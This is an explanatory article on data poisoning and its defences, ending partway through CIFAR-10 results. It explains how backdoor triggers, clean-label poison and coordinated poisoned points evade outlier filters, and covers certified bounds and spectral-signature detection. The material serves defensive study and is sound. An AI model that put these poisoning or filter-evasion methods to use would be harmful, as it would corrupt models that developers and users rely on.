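# Defending model training against poisoned data by assuming structure in clean features

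## Poisoned training data and what a defender can observe

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change how a machine learning model behaves. It is possible because most builders of large models collect images and text from the web or record what users upload, so anyone who can open an account or put up a web page may be able to insert poisoned examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed two years later. NIST says an attacker with limited money could now control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) cites a survey in which organisations feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning.

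Some defences try to find and remove poisoned examples before training. They rely on the assumption that clean examples of the same kind share some regular pattern that poisoned examples break. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which sort images into a fixed list of classes. The approach is harder to apply to language models, which have no such list.

### Classifiers, features and representations

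The usual test bed is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including deer, trucks, birds and ships. The training set has 50,000 images, with 5,000 per class, and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 per class.

A classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one of the ten labels. Its output also depends on its parameters, numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on one labelled image. For a two-way question (deer or not deer, coded y = +1 or −1), a common choice is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s), where s is the model's score for the image. A deer with a score of 3 has a loss of 0, and a deer with a score of −2 has a loss of 3. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the total loss over the training set.

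The total training loss includes correct and deliberately false labels in the same way. The loss for a truck labeled "deer" is added just like the loss for a real deer, and training adjusts the parameters to fit both.

A feature is any measured property of an input. The raw features of a CIFAR-10 image are its 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours). These are poorly suited to finding poison, since two photographs of deer can differ in nearly all of them. A neural network computes more useful features. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie et al., 2022) splits the network into a feature extractor, which turns the image x into a vector f(x), and a final linear layer, which turns that vector into a label. The vector is the representation of x. A defender can also use the activations of an earlier layer. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong et al., 2021)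 used a middle layer in its CIFAR-10 experiments, which represented each image as a list of 4,096 numbers.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make the model perform badly overall, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early example from 2008, a poisoned spam filter flagged so much legitimate mail that it became useless. This kind of damage tends to show up in ordinary performance metrics.

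A targeted attack changes the prediction on only one or a few chosen inputs, so it barely affects average accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack on speech recognition that changed how the system classified one person's utterance of one digit.

An attacker plants a backdoor by poisoning the training data so that the model gives an output the attacker chose (the target class) whenever an input contains a certain pattern (the trigger). In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used triggers as small as one off-colour pixel, which a viewer could mistake for a bit of cloud or dirt. With 250 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set, their models put close to 90% of test images containing the trigger into the target class. The same models classified 92 to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, which matches a model trained on clean data,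 so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. However, a backdoor is useful only to an attacker who can also get the trigger into inputs after deployment.

A proof that a defence keeps overall error low is only weak evidence that it prevents backdoors, because a backdoored model has low overall error by design.

### Mislabelled and clean-label poison

In the simplest backdoor attack, the poisoned images carry false labels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) and much of the literature call this dirty-label poison. Hayase and colleagues mostly use pictures of trucks with a trigger added and the label "deer". A person who saw the picture and the label together would notice the mismatch at once, but nobody looks through 50,000 images, let alone a billion.

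In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct to a person. A poisoned picture of a deer is labeled "deer", so human review doesn't catch it. The attack is realistic wherever outsiders supply examples and somebody else labels them. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform and antivirus software then assigns the label.

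Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out successfully. NIST says they typically need more poisoned examples. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set out to test detectors against four such attacks on three image datasets, counting an attack as effective if it worked on more than 80% of inputs with the trigger. All four met this threshold on CIFAR-10, but three of the four did not on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have more classes and fewer images per class.

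### What each side knows and controls

In the usual threat model, the attacker has the training data but the defender runs the training. Tran and colleagues assume such an attacker, who also knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, also let the attacker know the defence. They concede that this may look generous, but follow the long-standing principle in computer security that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. *TraceGuard* (2026), which deals with paired images and text, likewise allows for an attacker who knows its filter completely and designs poison to evade it.

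A smaller difference is whether the attacker can change existing data. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker only add points, reasoning that systems take in new reviews and uploads all the time, while changing old records would require a break-in. Qi and colleagues let the attacker alter a small part of the existing set.

The defender sees every training image and its label, chooses which network to train, and can read any activation inside it. But according to Yang and colleagues, the defender does not know whether any of the data is poisoned, how much of it is, which attack was used, what the trigger looks like, or which class is the target.

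Defences also differ in whether they require a small set of images known to be clean. Yang and colleagues assume the defender has one (30 images per class by default, so 300 for CIFAR-10), while Hayase and colleagues do not. A company with a budget for hand-checking could easily check that many images, but the two kinds of defence are still solving different problems, and a comparison of their detection rates should allow for that.

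### Two meanings of the poison fraction

Papers report the amount of poison as a fraction, ε, but use different denominators. Hayase and colleagues divide the number of poisoned examples by the number of clean examples with the target label. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images give ε = 250/5,000 = 5%. Steinhardt and colleagues divide by the number of clean points in the whole dataset, so the same 250 images would give ε = 250/50,000 = 0.5%.

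Yang and colleagues measure poison as a share of the entire training set, so their "5%" on CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, ten times as many as Hayase and colleagues' 5%. If those 2,500 are mislabelled images from other classes, they are added to the target class's 5,000 genuine images and make up a third of everything under that label. The gap between the share of the dataset and the share of the target class widens with the number of classes. On CIFAR-100, where each class has 500 training images, a clean-label attack on 0.1% of the dataset takes up 10% of its target class.

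For a detector that examines one class at a time, the poisoned fraction of the class is more informative than the poisoned fraction of the whole training set, because it determines the size of the poisoned group relative to the clean group in that class.

### Train, score, remove, retrain

Tran and colleagues laid down the procedure that most later defences follow with variations.

1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
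2. Run every training image through the network and record its representation.
3. Within each class, give every image an outlier score, a number saying how far its representation departs from the structure expected of clean images.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The defender first trains a network on the untrusted data and uses it only to find the poisoned images. This works because the network has learned the backdoor. To classify a truck as a deer because of one pixel, the network has to turn that pixel into a strong signal somewhere in its layers, and that signal sets the poisoned images apart. Tran and colleagues also tried scoring the raw pixels, but the signal there was too weak to detect.

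Step 4 requires a rule for how many images to remove. Tran and colleagues assume a known upper bound on the number of poisoned images and remove one and a half times that many as a safety margin. With a bound of 250, they remove 375 images, so at least 125 clean images are lost even when the scores are perfect. Their algorithm does this in every class because it does not know which one is the target, so on CIFAR-10 it removes 3,750 images in total, or 7.5% of the training set. Hayase and colleagues use the same factor but first identify the class that contains the poison, so they remove only 375. Yang and colleagues set the cut-off using the scores of their trusted clean images, so they do not need to estimate the amount of poison.

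### Why a filter needs an assumption about clean data

The whole procedure depends on step 3, which requires some prior idea of what clean data look like. The same is true of outlier detection in elementary statistics. *What are outliers in the data?*, a page of NIST's statistics handbook, defines an outlier as an observation at an abnormal distance from the others, and notes that this leaves the analyst to decide what counts as abnormal. Its worked example has 90 numbers, the largest of them 1,441. One standard rule, based on the spread of the middle half of the data, sets the upper limit at 1,211, which makes 1,441 an outlier. A stricter version of the rule, applied to the same data, sets the limit at about 1,680 and finds no outliers.

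Unlike the handbook's analyst, a defender without trusted clean images has to learn what normal data look like from the same collection the attacker has tampered with. Each defence therefore assumes something about clean data, such as that they lie near their class average or vary only in certain directions. There are theoretical reasons to think some such assumption is unavoidable. If the assumption is true, the defence may work, but an attacker who knows it will look for poison that satisfies it.

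Defenders need a filter because, as Steinhardt and colleagues point out, a single poisoned point can in some cases change a model arbitrarily. An average is the simplest example. Changing one of 5,000 numbers by 5,000,000 changes their average by 1,000, whatever the other 4,999 are. Models that minimise a total loss can share this weakness. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under stated conditions, one poisoned example can with high probability plant a backdoor in linear models and in a common type of neural network, even if the attacker knows none of the individual training points. The paper leaves open whether an outlier filter would catch the example.

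### Measuring a defence

Suppose an attacker adds 250 images of trucks labelled as deer to the training data, and a defender flags 375 images, all labelled as deer. The counts in this example are invented.

| Training images | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poisoned, labelled deer | 240 | 10 | 250 |
| Clean, labelled deer | 135 | 4,865 | 5,000 |
| Clean, other nine labels | 0 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
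| All | 375 | 49,875 | 50,250 |

The elimination rate, or true positive rate, is the share of poisoned images that the defence flags, here 240/250, or 96%. The sacrifice rate, or false positive rate, is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. This rate depends on which images are counted. It is 135/50,000, or 0.27%, over the whole dataset, but 2.7% within the deer class. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, here 240/375, or 64%.

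Precision can be low even when the other two rates are good, because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones. A detector that caught all 250 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones would flag 2,750 images, only 9% of them poisoned.

These three figures describe the filter, and two more describe the model after retraining. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. If the target class is deer, and the defender puts the trigger on 1,000 test images of trucks and the new model classifies 8 as deer, the rate is 0.8%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, say 9,250 of 10,000, or 92.5%.

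The attack success rate does not fall in proportion to the amount of poison removed. In Hayase and colleagues' experiments with a one-pixel trigger and no defence, 250 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 89%, and 125 still gave 63%. The attack became ineffective only at around 64 images. These results suggest that the ten poisoned images left after filtering in the table are probably harmless, but that a filter that caught half the poison would have achieved rather little.

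Clean accuracy can also change little when the model gets much worse on one class. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images show deer, so a filter that lowered the new model's accuracy on deer by ten percentage points would lower overall accuracy by only one. Yang and colleagues report accuracy on the target class separately.

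## Limiting the harm of points that pass a distance filter

A measured detection rate covers only the attacks tested, and no experiment can test every possible attack. Steinhardt and colleagues instead assumed that the poison gets past the filter and calculated how much damage it could then do. If the filter keeps only points from a small enough region, the damage can be small whatever the attack.

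### The feasible set

The classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature of an input x by that feature's weight and adds the results to get a score, written ⟨θ, x⟩, where θ is the list of weights. It assigns x to class +1 if the score is positive and class −1 if it is negative. Training minimises the hinge loss, which makes the classifier a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear classifier. The attacker adds εn poisoned points to the n clean training points, so ε = 3% means three poisoned points for every hundred clean ones.

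The feasible set F contains every pair of input and label that the filter would keep. The label matters because a photograph that is ordinary for a truck may be very odd for a deer. The sphere filter keeps points that lie within a distance r_y of μ_y, the centre (average) of the class on their label:

F_sphere = {(x, y) : ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y}

The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two class centres. Writing μ_−y for the centre of the other class and s_y for the threshold:

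F_slab = {(x, y) : |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y}

A truck labelled "deer" is likely to lie far along this line, so the slab can remove it even when a sphere wide enough for the ordinary variation among deer would let it through. But the slab does not limit how far a point can lie from the line. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore keep only points that pass both filters.

Both formulas need the class centres. Steinhardt and colleagues begin with a defender who knows the true centres. Real defenders don't, but this best case is useful because a dataset that is easy to poison even then is seriously vulnerable in practice.

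### From the filter to a bound

The goal is to limit the test loss, the model's average loss on new data, under the worst attack whose points all lie in the feasible set. Three approximations turn this into a quantity that can be computed.

1. The average loss on the clean training points stands in for the test loss. This fails if the model overfits, meaning that it fits accidents of the training set that new data do not share. Limiting the size of the weights guards against this, and the possible gap also shrinks with the square root of the number of training points.
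2. The loss on clean and poisoned points together stands in for the loss on the clean points. The hinge loss is never negative, so adding points can only raise the total, and this step never understates the harm. It can overstate it badly, though, if the final model fits the poison poorly, because then much of the loss falls on the poisoned points and does no damage.
3. The defender trains on all the clean points, although a real filter also removes some of them. This fails when the filter is so strict that it discards clean points the model needs.

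What remains is a contest in which the attacker picks poisoned points from F, the defender picks the θ with the lowest total loss, and the attacker wants that lowest loss to be as high as possible. It is hard to solve directly because every choice of poison leads to a different θ. Steinhardt and colleagues reverse the order, fixing θ first and letting the attacker respond to it. This can only help the attacker, so the result is still an upper limit. It is also far easier to calculate. Once θ is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss regardless of the others, so the worst attack puts all εn of them at whichever feasible point has the largest loss. This gives

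U(θ) = (average loss on the clean points) + ε × (largest loss of any point in F)

Every θ gives a valid upper limit on the worst-case loss, and the defender wants the smallest. For the hinge loss, U is convex, so an algorithm can find its minimum step by step without getting stuck in a false one. The same calculation also produces a candidate attack, whose loss is a lower limit on the worst case and approaches the upper limit as the dataset grows.

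A limit on average hinge loss also limits the error rate. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.07 means that at most 7% of points are misclassified. This limit can overestimate the error, since one badly misclassified point may have a loss of 9 and still count as a single error. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* that the bound applies to a substitute for classification error and may be quite loose.

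The method has two larger restrictions. The proof holds only for a convex loss, so it does not cover a neural network trained from scratch, where an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum. Calculating U also requires the clean data, which a defender under attack does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues present the method as a way to test a defence on known datasets at the design stage.

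### A worked example

Suppose the only filter is a sphere of radius r around each class centre. The loss of a point is max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩), so the worst feasible point is the one with the lowest y⟨θ, x⟩. At the class centre this quantity is y⟨θ, μ_y⟩, the class margin. Moving a distance r away from the centre can lower it by at most r‖θ‖, and lowers it by exactly that much if the move is directly against the weights. The largest loss is therefore

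max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r‖θ‖)

Suppose ‖θ‖ = 1, the margin is 2 for both classes, and the attacker adds 3% poison. With r = 1.5, the largest loss is 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the poison adds at most 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 to U. Even the worst feasible point has a score of 0.5 on the correct side, so the classifier agrees with its label. With r = 10, the largest loss is 1 − 2 + 10 = 9, and the poison can add up to 0.27. In terms of error, the possible harm rises from 1.5 to 27 percentage points with the same classifier and the same amount of poison.

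The defender can recover some of this by choosing a different θ. Halving all the weights reduces the largest loss at r = 10 from 9 to 5 and the poison term from 0.27 to 0.15. But clean points that scored between 1 and 2 on the correct side now score below 1 and start to incur a loss. Minimising U finds the θ that best balances these two effects.

### Results on images and text

Steinhardt and colleagues tried this on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST-1-7) and dogs from fish (Dogfish), and on text, including IMDB film reviews labelled positive or negative. The table shows the errors under the attacks they ran, while the certified limit applies to any attack, subject to the approximations above.

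| Dataset | Training points | Features | Class centres | Poison (ε) | Error without poison | Error under attack | Certified limit |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | known | 30% | about 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | known | 30% | about 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | known | 3% | 12% | 23% | – |
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% | – |
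| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% | – |

The two image tasks are resilient when the defender knows the true centres. An attacker who adds almost a third as many points as there are clean ones cannot push the error above 7% on one task or 10% on the other. On IMDB, adding a tenth of that proportion nearly doubles the error, even though the defender knows the true centres there too.

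A defender cannot choose the sphere's radius r freely, because the sphere has to hold most of the clean points. If each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, clean points typically lie about √d from their centre, where d is the number of features. A radius of 1.5 therefore suits about two such features, and a radius of 10 suits a hundred. Each feature unrelated to the class makes the sphere larger without moving the class centres apart. An attacker can place a poisoned point at the full radius in the one direction that harms the classifier, whereas a clean point's distance from the centre is spread over all the irrelevant directions.

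Steinhardt and colleagues give essentially this explanation for IMDB, where each of the 89,527 features corresponds to one word and most words are weak evidence of whether the reviewer liked the film. The slab ignores irrelevant directions, so it would limit the loss however many other features there were if θ pointed exactly along the line between the centres. But a trained θ generally points somewhat off that line, and poison can tilt it further.

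Vulnerability to poisoning depends on more than the number of features. Dogfish has more features than training points and still resists attack, probably because its features come from a neural network already trained to recognise objects, so dogs and fish lie far apart. A model can also be accurate on clean data yet easy to poison. A spam filter trained on emails from the company Enron misclassifies only 3% of clean test emails, but is about as easy to poison as the IMDB classifier.

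*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) isolates the effect of dimension in two artificial tasks. In both, the model updates after every new example, the attacker adds one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, and the filter only limits the length of the input vector. In the first task, the input is a single number, 1 or −1, whose sign is the label, and the attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features, and each clean example has a non-zero value in only one of them. With a probability above 99%, the attacker can make the model wrong on at least half of the first million clean examples. Clean data repair the damage slowly because each clean example corrects only one of the 10,000 weights.

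In experiments on four real datasets, Wang and colleagues found that the slab was the strongest filter they tried. It could keep 70 to 80% of the clean examples and still stop an attacker from steering the model to a chosen target. Stricter filters sometimes removed so many clean examples that the model learned too slowly. However, their defender calculated the centres from a clean set that the attacker could not alter.

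### When the poison moves the centres

Without such a set, the defender has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. On MNIST-1-7 with 30% poison, this raises the error under attack from at most 4% to 40%, not far from guessing (last two rows of the table).

The filter weakens as poison is added, because the poisoned points pull the estimated centre of their class towards them. Suppose the two classes are equally large and all the poison carries the same label. At ε = 30%, that class contains 0.5n clean points and 0.3n poisoned ones, so poison makes up 37.5% of it. If the poisoned points all lie on the same side of the true centre, at a distance D, the estimated centre moves 0.375D towards them. They are then only 0.625D from the estimated centre, so a sphere of radius r around it lets them lie up to 1.6r from the true centre. At ε = 3%, poison makes up 5.7% of the class, and the limit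 is only 1.06r.

Moving an estimated centre harms the slab filter more, because the slab measures distance along the line between the two estimated centres. Moving either one turns that line, so the filter measures in the wrong direction. Steinhardt and colleagues found that poisoned points could pass while lying well beyond the centre of the opposite class.

With 5% poison or less, they could still certify both image datasets using estimated centres. A defender who expects more poison can replace the plain average with an estimate of the centre that a minority of bad points cannot move far.

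The filter therefore fails for different reasons on IMDB and MNIST-1-7. On IMDB, the feasible set is too large even though the true centres are known. On MNIST-1-7, the set is small enough until the attacker moves it. Better estimates of the centres address only the MNIST-1-7 problem.

### Five filters against coordinated poison

Defenders might hope that describing normal data by something other than distance from a class centre would work better on text. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each filter gives every training point an outlier score and discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores.

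| Filter | Outlier score of a point (x, y) | Assumption about clean points |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (the sphere) | ‖x − μ_y‖ | They lie near their class centre |
| Slab | \|⟨μ₊ − μ₋, x − μ_y⟩\| | They lie near their class centre along the line between the two centres |
| Loss | The loss at (x, y) of a model trained on all the data | A model trained on everything fits them well |
| SVD | The length of the part of x outside the data's main directions | A few directions describe them almost completely |
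| k-NN | The distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 5 | They have close neighbours |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to find the directions in which a set of vectors is largest. All five filters use the poisoned data to estimate what is normal.

The attacker could add 3% poison but did not know which of the five filters the defender would use, so the poisoned points had to work against all of them. Even with the most effective filter for each dataset, error rose from 3% to about 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, the two text datasets. The image tasks were less affected. The one attack that Koh and colleagues ran on both image datasets had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7 and raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8%.

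The poisoned points got through because they were coordinated. Outlier detectors suit anomalies that arise independently, such as faulty sensor readings, but an attacker chooses all the poisoned points together and can make them look normal next to one another. The k-NN filter looks for points without close neighbours, so it can miss poisoned points that resemble each other. A consistent group of poisoned points can also weaken the SVD filter by influencing the main directions, and the loss filter by influencing the trained model. The L2 and slab filters are less vulnerable to this at 3% poison because the centres hardly move, but their feasible sets on text are large enough to contain harmful points.

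Some filters were much more useful than others. Koh and colleagues consider the L2 filter essential, because without some limit on distance an attacker can change the model arbitrarily. The slab filter lowered the error under attack by a few percentage points, as did the loss filter on the Enron emails. Dropping the k-NN and SVD filters would have made no difference.

The loss filter did much better when the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function from the one the attacker had planned for. It then greatly reduced the damage, while the attacks still worked against the other four filters. This offers some protection in practice, but it relies on the attacker not finding out how the defender trains the model.

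These results also cast doubt on filters' earlier successes, because stopping attacks designed without the filter in mind is an easy test. The filters stopped every existing attack that Koh and colleagues tried. Paudice and colleagues likewise found that attacks designed purely for maximum damage produce points quite unlike genuine ones, which an outlier detector can remove. They found that mislabeling ordinary points was much harder to detect, and so did more harm once a filter was in place. Koh and colleagues, however, found mislabeling alone far less damaging than poison designed with the filters in mind.

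Koh and colleagues doubt that a better model of real data would solve this problem. Even a defender with a perfect description of the clean data could not prevent the attacker from shifting the data's average, because each poisoned point can be plausible on its own while all of them pull the average in the same direction.

They see more promise in changing the loss. If the defender could directly minimise the number of mistakes on the training set, poison equal to 3% of the clean data could raise the error on the clean training points by at most three percentage points, because each poisoned point counts as at most one mistake. The hinge loss has no upper limit, which is why a single point at r = 10 in the worked example could count nine times. However, minimising mistakes directly is computationally hard in general, and losses with an upper limit are not convex, so the attacker may be able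 to push training towards a bad solution.

### Targeted poisoning without an assumption about features

All these limits concern average error, which an attacker with a single target barely changes. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study this kind of attacker and assume nothing about the features. The attacker sees the training set and the test example, then alters up to a share η of the training examples in order to make the learner wrong on that test example. (Unlike ε, η counts altered examples, so clean data disappear as poison comes in.)

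The harm poisoned points can do depends on how flexible the classifier is. This is measured by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, d is roughly the number of features. Earlier work showed that if one of the available rules is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to dη, where η is the fraction of the training data that is poisoned. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that without a perfect rule, the best achievable excess over the error of the best rule is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. This is much larger than dη when poison is scarce. With d = 10 and η = 0.01%, dη is 0.1% and √(dη) is 3.2%, ignoring constants.

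To achieve this rate, the learner has to make random choices. In the simplest case, a learner sees 50,000 tosses of a fair coin and has to predict the next one. No learner can do better than 50%. Suppose it predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads usually falls within about 224 of 25,000, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can alter 224 of the recorded ones, or 0.45%, can make the learner wrong more than 95% of the time. Earlier work had shown that any learner without randomness can be made to fail in a similar way.

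The learner can pick about 1/η tosses at random, here some 220, and follow their majority. On average only one of them is altered, and one toss seldom changes the majority among 220. But a small sample cannot reliably distinguish a slightly biased coin from a fair one. For general classifiers, Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that picks a rule at random, where a rule's probability falls exponentially as its training error rises. They also show that a learner can achieve the same guarantee even when the attacker sees its random choices in advance.

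More data do not help if the poisoned share stays the same. For every learner there is some fixed source of data on which the excess error keeps returning to the order of √(dη), however large the training set grows. For a linear classifier on the 784 pixels of MNIST-1-7, dη reaches 1 when η is about 0.13%, and beyond that the theory gives no guarantee. This result concerns the worst possible data, and the error on real datasets can be much lower. But a guarantee against several per cent of poison requires something more, such as a favourable arrangement of the features or, for individual predictions, an ensemble of models trained on separate parts of the data.

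One could also try to measure how vulnerable a particular prediction is to poisoning of a given dataset. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) do this in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* for an attacker who can change only labels. They prove that finding the smallest number of label changes that would flip a prediction is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. An efficient exact method is therefore unlikely to exist, so they calculate upper and lower bounds on that number instead. In one case, changing two training labels caused a linear model to misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels. A defender would rely on the lower bounds, but these averaged less than one label on 11 of the 15 datasets.

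## Detecting poison by the direction of greatest variance

A sphere around a class centre limits how far a point can lie from the centre, but not in which direction. Measuring how the whole class spreads in each direction can reveal a group of poisoned points that each look ordinary on their own. Tran and colleagues built a backdoor detector on this idea in 2018. They use the term "spectral signature" for the extra spread that poison causes, after the spectrum of a matrix (its list of eigenvalues).

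### Covariance and its top eigenvector

The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean. When points have several features, their variance along a direction is the variance of their projections onto a line in that direction. The covariance matrix Σ has a row and a column for each feature. Its diagonal entries are the features' variances, and its other entries measure how strongly two features rise and fall together. For any vector u of length 1, the variance along u is uᵀΣu.

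An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that multiplication by Σ stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. The top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue, is the direction in which the points vary most, and its eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.

Suppose there are only two features, and clean points have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Poison makes up 5% of the class and has the same spread, but its centre lies 11 units to the right. The poison raises the horizontal variance to about 6.7 and leaves the vertical variance at 1, so the top eigenvector points toward the poison. If each point's score is its squared distance from the class average along that direction, clean points score about 1 on average and poisoned points about 110.

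The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a minority of bad data cannot move far. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) shows that bad points which line up in some direction create a large eigenvalue in the data's covariance matrix, and many of them lie far from the average along the matching eigenvector. That result applies when the clean data has the same variance in every direction, which is not true of a neural network's representations.

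Tran and colleagues expect the poison to create the data's main direction, so they flag the points furthest along it. The SVD filter that Koh and colleagues tested makes nearly the opposite assumption, since it flags points that lie outside the data's main directions.

### How far apart the two groups must be

Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class and W the distribution of poisoned ones. The defender sees the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW. Here ε is the poisoned share of everything under the label, so 250 poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones make ε about 4.8%. Write μ_F for the mean of the mixture and v for the top eigenvector of its covariance. Tran and colleagues call D and W ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t > 0 such that

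Pr[|⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t] < ε for a clean point X, and

Pr[|⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t] < ε for a poisoned point X.

Along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean points lie farther from the class average than the threshold, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned points lie closer.

Their main lemma gives a condition under which this holds. Suppose ε is below 1/2 and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, written Σ_D, Σ_W ⪯ σ²I. Let Δ = μ_D − μ_W be the gap between the two means. If

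‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then the groups are ε-spectrally separable. The required gap is about 11σ at ε = 5%, 7.7σ at 10% and 24σ at 1%, so scarcer poison has to stand further away. These are orders of magnitude, since Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary and did not try to improve them. The condition is also stricter than it may look, because the direction in which the points spread most determines σ.

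The proof has three steps, shown here with ε = 5% and a gap of 11σ.

1. The covariance of the mixture is Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. The first two terms average the spread within each group. The third comes from the gap between the groups and adds variance only in directions that have some component along Δ. Along Δ itself it adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², or 5.7σ². Directions at right angles to Δ still have a variance of at most σ².
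2. The top eigenvector v must have at least as much variance as the direction of Δ. This gives ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ vᵀΣ_F v ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩². Rearranging shows that ⟨v, Δ⟩² is at least 82% of ‖Δ‖², so v lies within about 25 degrees of Δ. Seen along v, the two means are still at least 9.9σ apart.
3. Chebyshev's inequality states that at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. With k = 1/√ε, at most 5% of each group lies more than 4.5σ from its own mean along v. A threshold about 5σ from the class average then leaves no more than about 5% of either group on the wrong side.

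Tran and colleagues conclude that removing the top ε share of points essentially guarantees removing all the poison, but the definition supports only a weaker claim. In a class of 5,000 images with 250 poisoned, it allows up to 237 clean images beyond the threshold, and all of them could rank above the poison. A defender who removed the top 375 images would then remove only 138 poisoned ones and leave 112, perhaps enough for a working backdoor. However, Chebyshev's inequality covers even the worst possible distributions. If the groups followed a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, fewer than one point in 100,000 would lie more than 4.5σ from its group's mean.

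The lemma also assumes that the defender knows the exact covariance of the mixture. A second version covers finite samples, but it raises the constant from 6 to 10, and the number of images n it requires grows with d log n/ε, where d is the number of features. With 4,096 features and ε = 5%, this expression is about 700,000, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. The theory therefore explains why the method could work on such data but does not guarantee that it will.

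### The algorithm

Once the defender has trained a network on all the data and recorded its representations, the algorithm does the following for each class.

1. Average the representations of the n images in the class and subtract this average from each one.
2. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix M, with n rows and d columns.
3. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and singular value decomposition finds it without building that matrix.
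4. Give each image the score τ = ((its representation − the average) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned images.

The method squares the score because v and −v are equally valid answers in step 3, so the poisoned images may have large positive or large negative projections. If the assumed maximum is 250 poisoned images, removing 1.5 times that number can still remove all of them when up to 125 clean images score higher.

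*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the method as one component of a newer defence, and explains that it should work because all images with the trigger share a consistent feature.

### Why the method needs a trained network

The lemma suggests why the method fails on raw pixels. A one-pixel trigger makes Δ small, while the ordinary variation between photographs makes σ large. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression on raw inputs. The large eigenvalues of the covariance come from differences between the class centres, and poison changes them in proportion to the poisoned share times the size of the trigger. Both are small in a realistic attack, so no new outlying eigenvalue should appear.

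Training increases Δ because the network amplifies the trigger to predict the label. Amplifying the differences between individual birds does not help with this prediction. Poisoned and clean images can therefore be far apart in the later layers, even though their pixels are similar.

Tran and colleagues compared several measurements on 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. None of them separated the two groups on raw pixels, not even projection onto the top eigenvector. On the representations, only that projection separated the groups clearly. Vector lengths differed somewhat but overlapped a lot, so a filter based on length alone would have missed much of the poison. The method worked on many of the later layers, and they report results for the layer where it removed the most poison on average.

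### Results on CIFAR-10

Adding poisoned planes to the bird class raised the top singular value of M from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the top value from 1,017 to 1,884.

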